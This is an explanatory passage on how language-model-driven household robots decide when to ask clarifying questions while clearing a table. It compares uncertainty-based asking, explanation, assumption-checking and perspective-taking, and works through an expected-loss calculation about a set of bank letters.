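The wine glass is a harder case, because this time the commander can see it and the robot can't. The glass isn't on the robot's map, so the robot can't draw a line to it. The robot could instead reverse the calculation and find places visible from the doorway but not from its own camera. The space behind the fruit bowl is one of these, so a careful robot would look there before lifting the bowl, even if it didn't suspect there was a glass.

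*Take That for Me* (2025) deals with a more recent version of the cone problem, in which a person uses a word like "that" for something out of view. The robot first tries to work out from the situation which object the person means, and a language model writes a clarifying question only if this fails.

A clear line of sight doesn't prove that the commander noticed an object, let alone remembers it. The robot also has to use the commander's position at the time of the order, because by the time the robot starts on the table, the commander is upstairs and can see a wardrobe.

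### When neither side suspects anything

The trials used different tasks and measures, so their percentages can't be compared. Instead, the table below gives predictions, based on how the methods work, of what each would do about four of the mishaps at the dining table. The two kinds of explanation share a row because both begin with a question from the commander.

| Method | What sets it off | Wine glass | Flowers | Bank letters | Plates on chairs |
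|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking when in doubt | The robot's uncertainty | No help | Asks, if unsure whether they are clutter | No help if it is sure they are rubbish | Asks, if it compares outcomes |
| Explaining | The commander's surprise | Explains the breakage | Explains, and the commander can correct it | Explains once someone misses them | Explains, and the commander can correct it |
| Checking what the order takes for granted | Every order | Looks behind the bowl, if hidden objects are on its list | Asks whether they should stay | Asks whether anyone needs them, if that is on its list | Checks how many guests need seats |
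| Calculating the commander's view | Every order | Looks behind the bowl | No help | No help | No help |

The bank letters are the hardest case. The owner doesn't think of them and the robot registers no uncertainty about them, so neither asks anything. Only a check that runs on every order could catch the mistake, and only if the language model identifies the right thing to check. It probably would identify letters, because people have written a great deal about losing important papers. It is much less likely to identify the chipped blue bowl that one family always washes by hand because it belonged to a grandmother. The robot might learn about the bowl by watching the family, if it inferred their concepts and goals together, but this would take more than one evening.

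Checking everything would also mean a lot of questions. If thirty objects lie on the table and the robot asks about each one, the owner could clear it faster alone. A calculation like Derner's can reduce the number of questions. The robot that gave a probability of 0.93 to recycling the letters has a 7 percent chance of being wrong. If losing them would mean two hours on the phone to the bank, the expected loss is 0.07 × 7,200 seconds, or about eight minutes. A question takes perhaps fifteen seconds, so the robot should ask, even though it would go ahead under KnowNo's threshold. If an old newspaper has the same 7 percent chance of being wanted, but losing it would cause only a minute's annoyance, the expected loss is about four seconds and the robot shouldn't ask.

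The weak point is the robot's estimate of 7 percent. If it had put the chance at one in a thousand, the expected loss would have been about seven seconds, and the same calculation would have led it to recycle the letters. Derner adjusted the probabilities using 432 practice orders with known answers, but such a collection leaves out a family's own exceptions.
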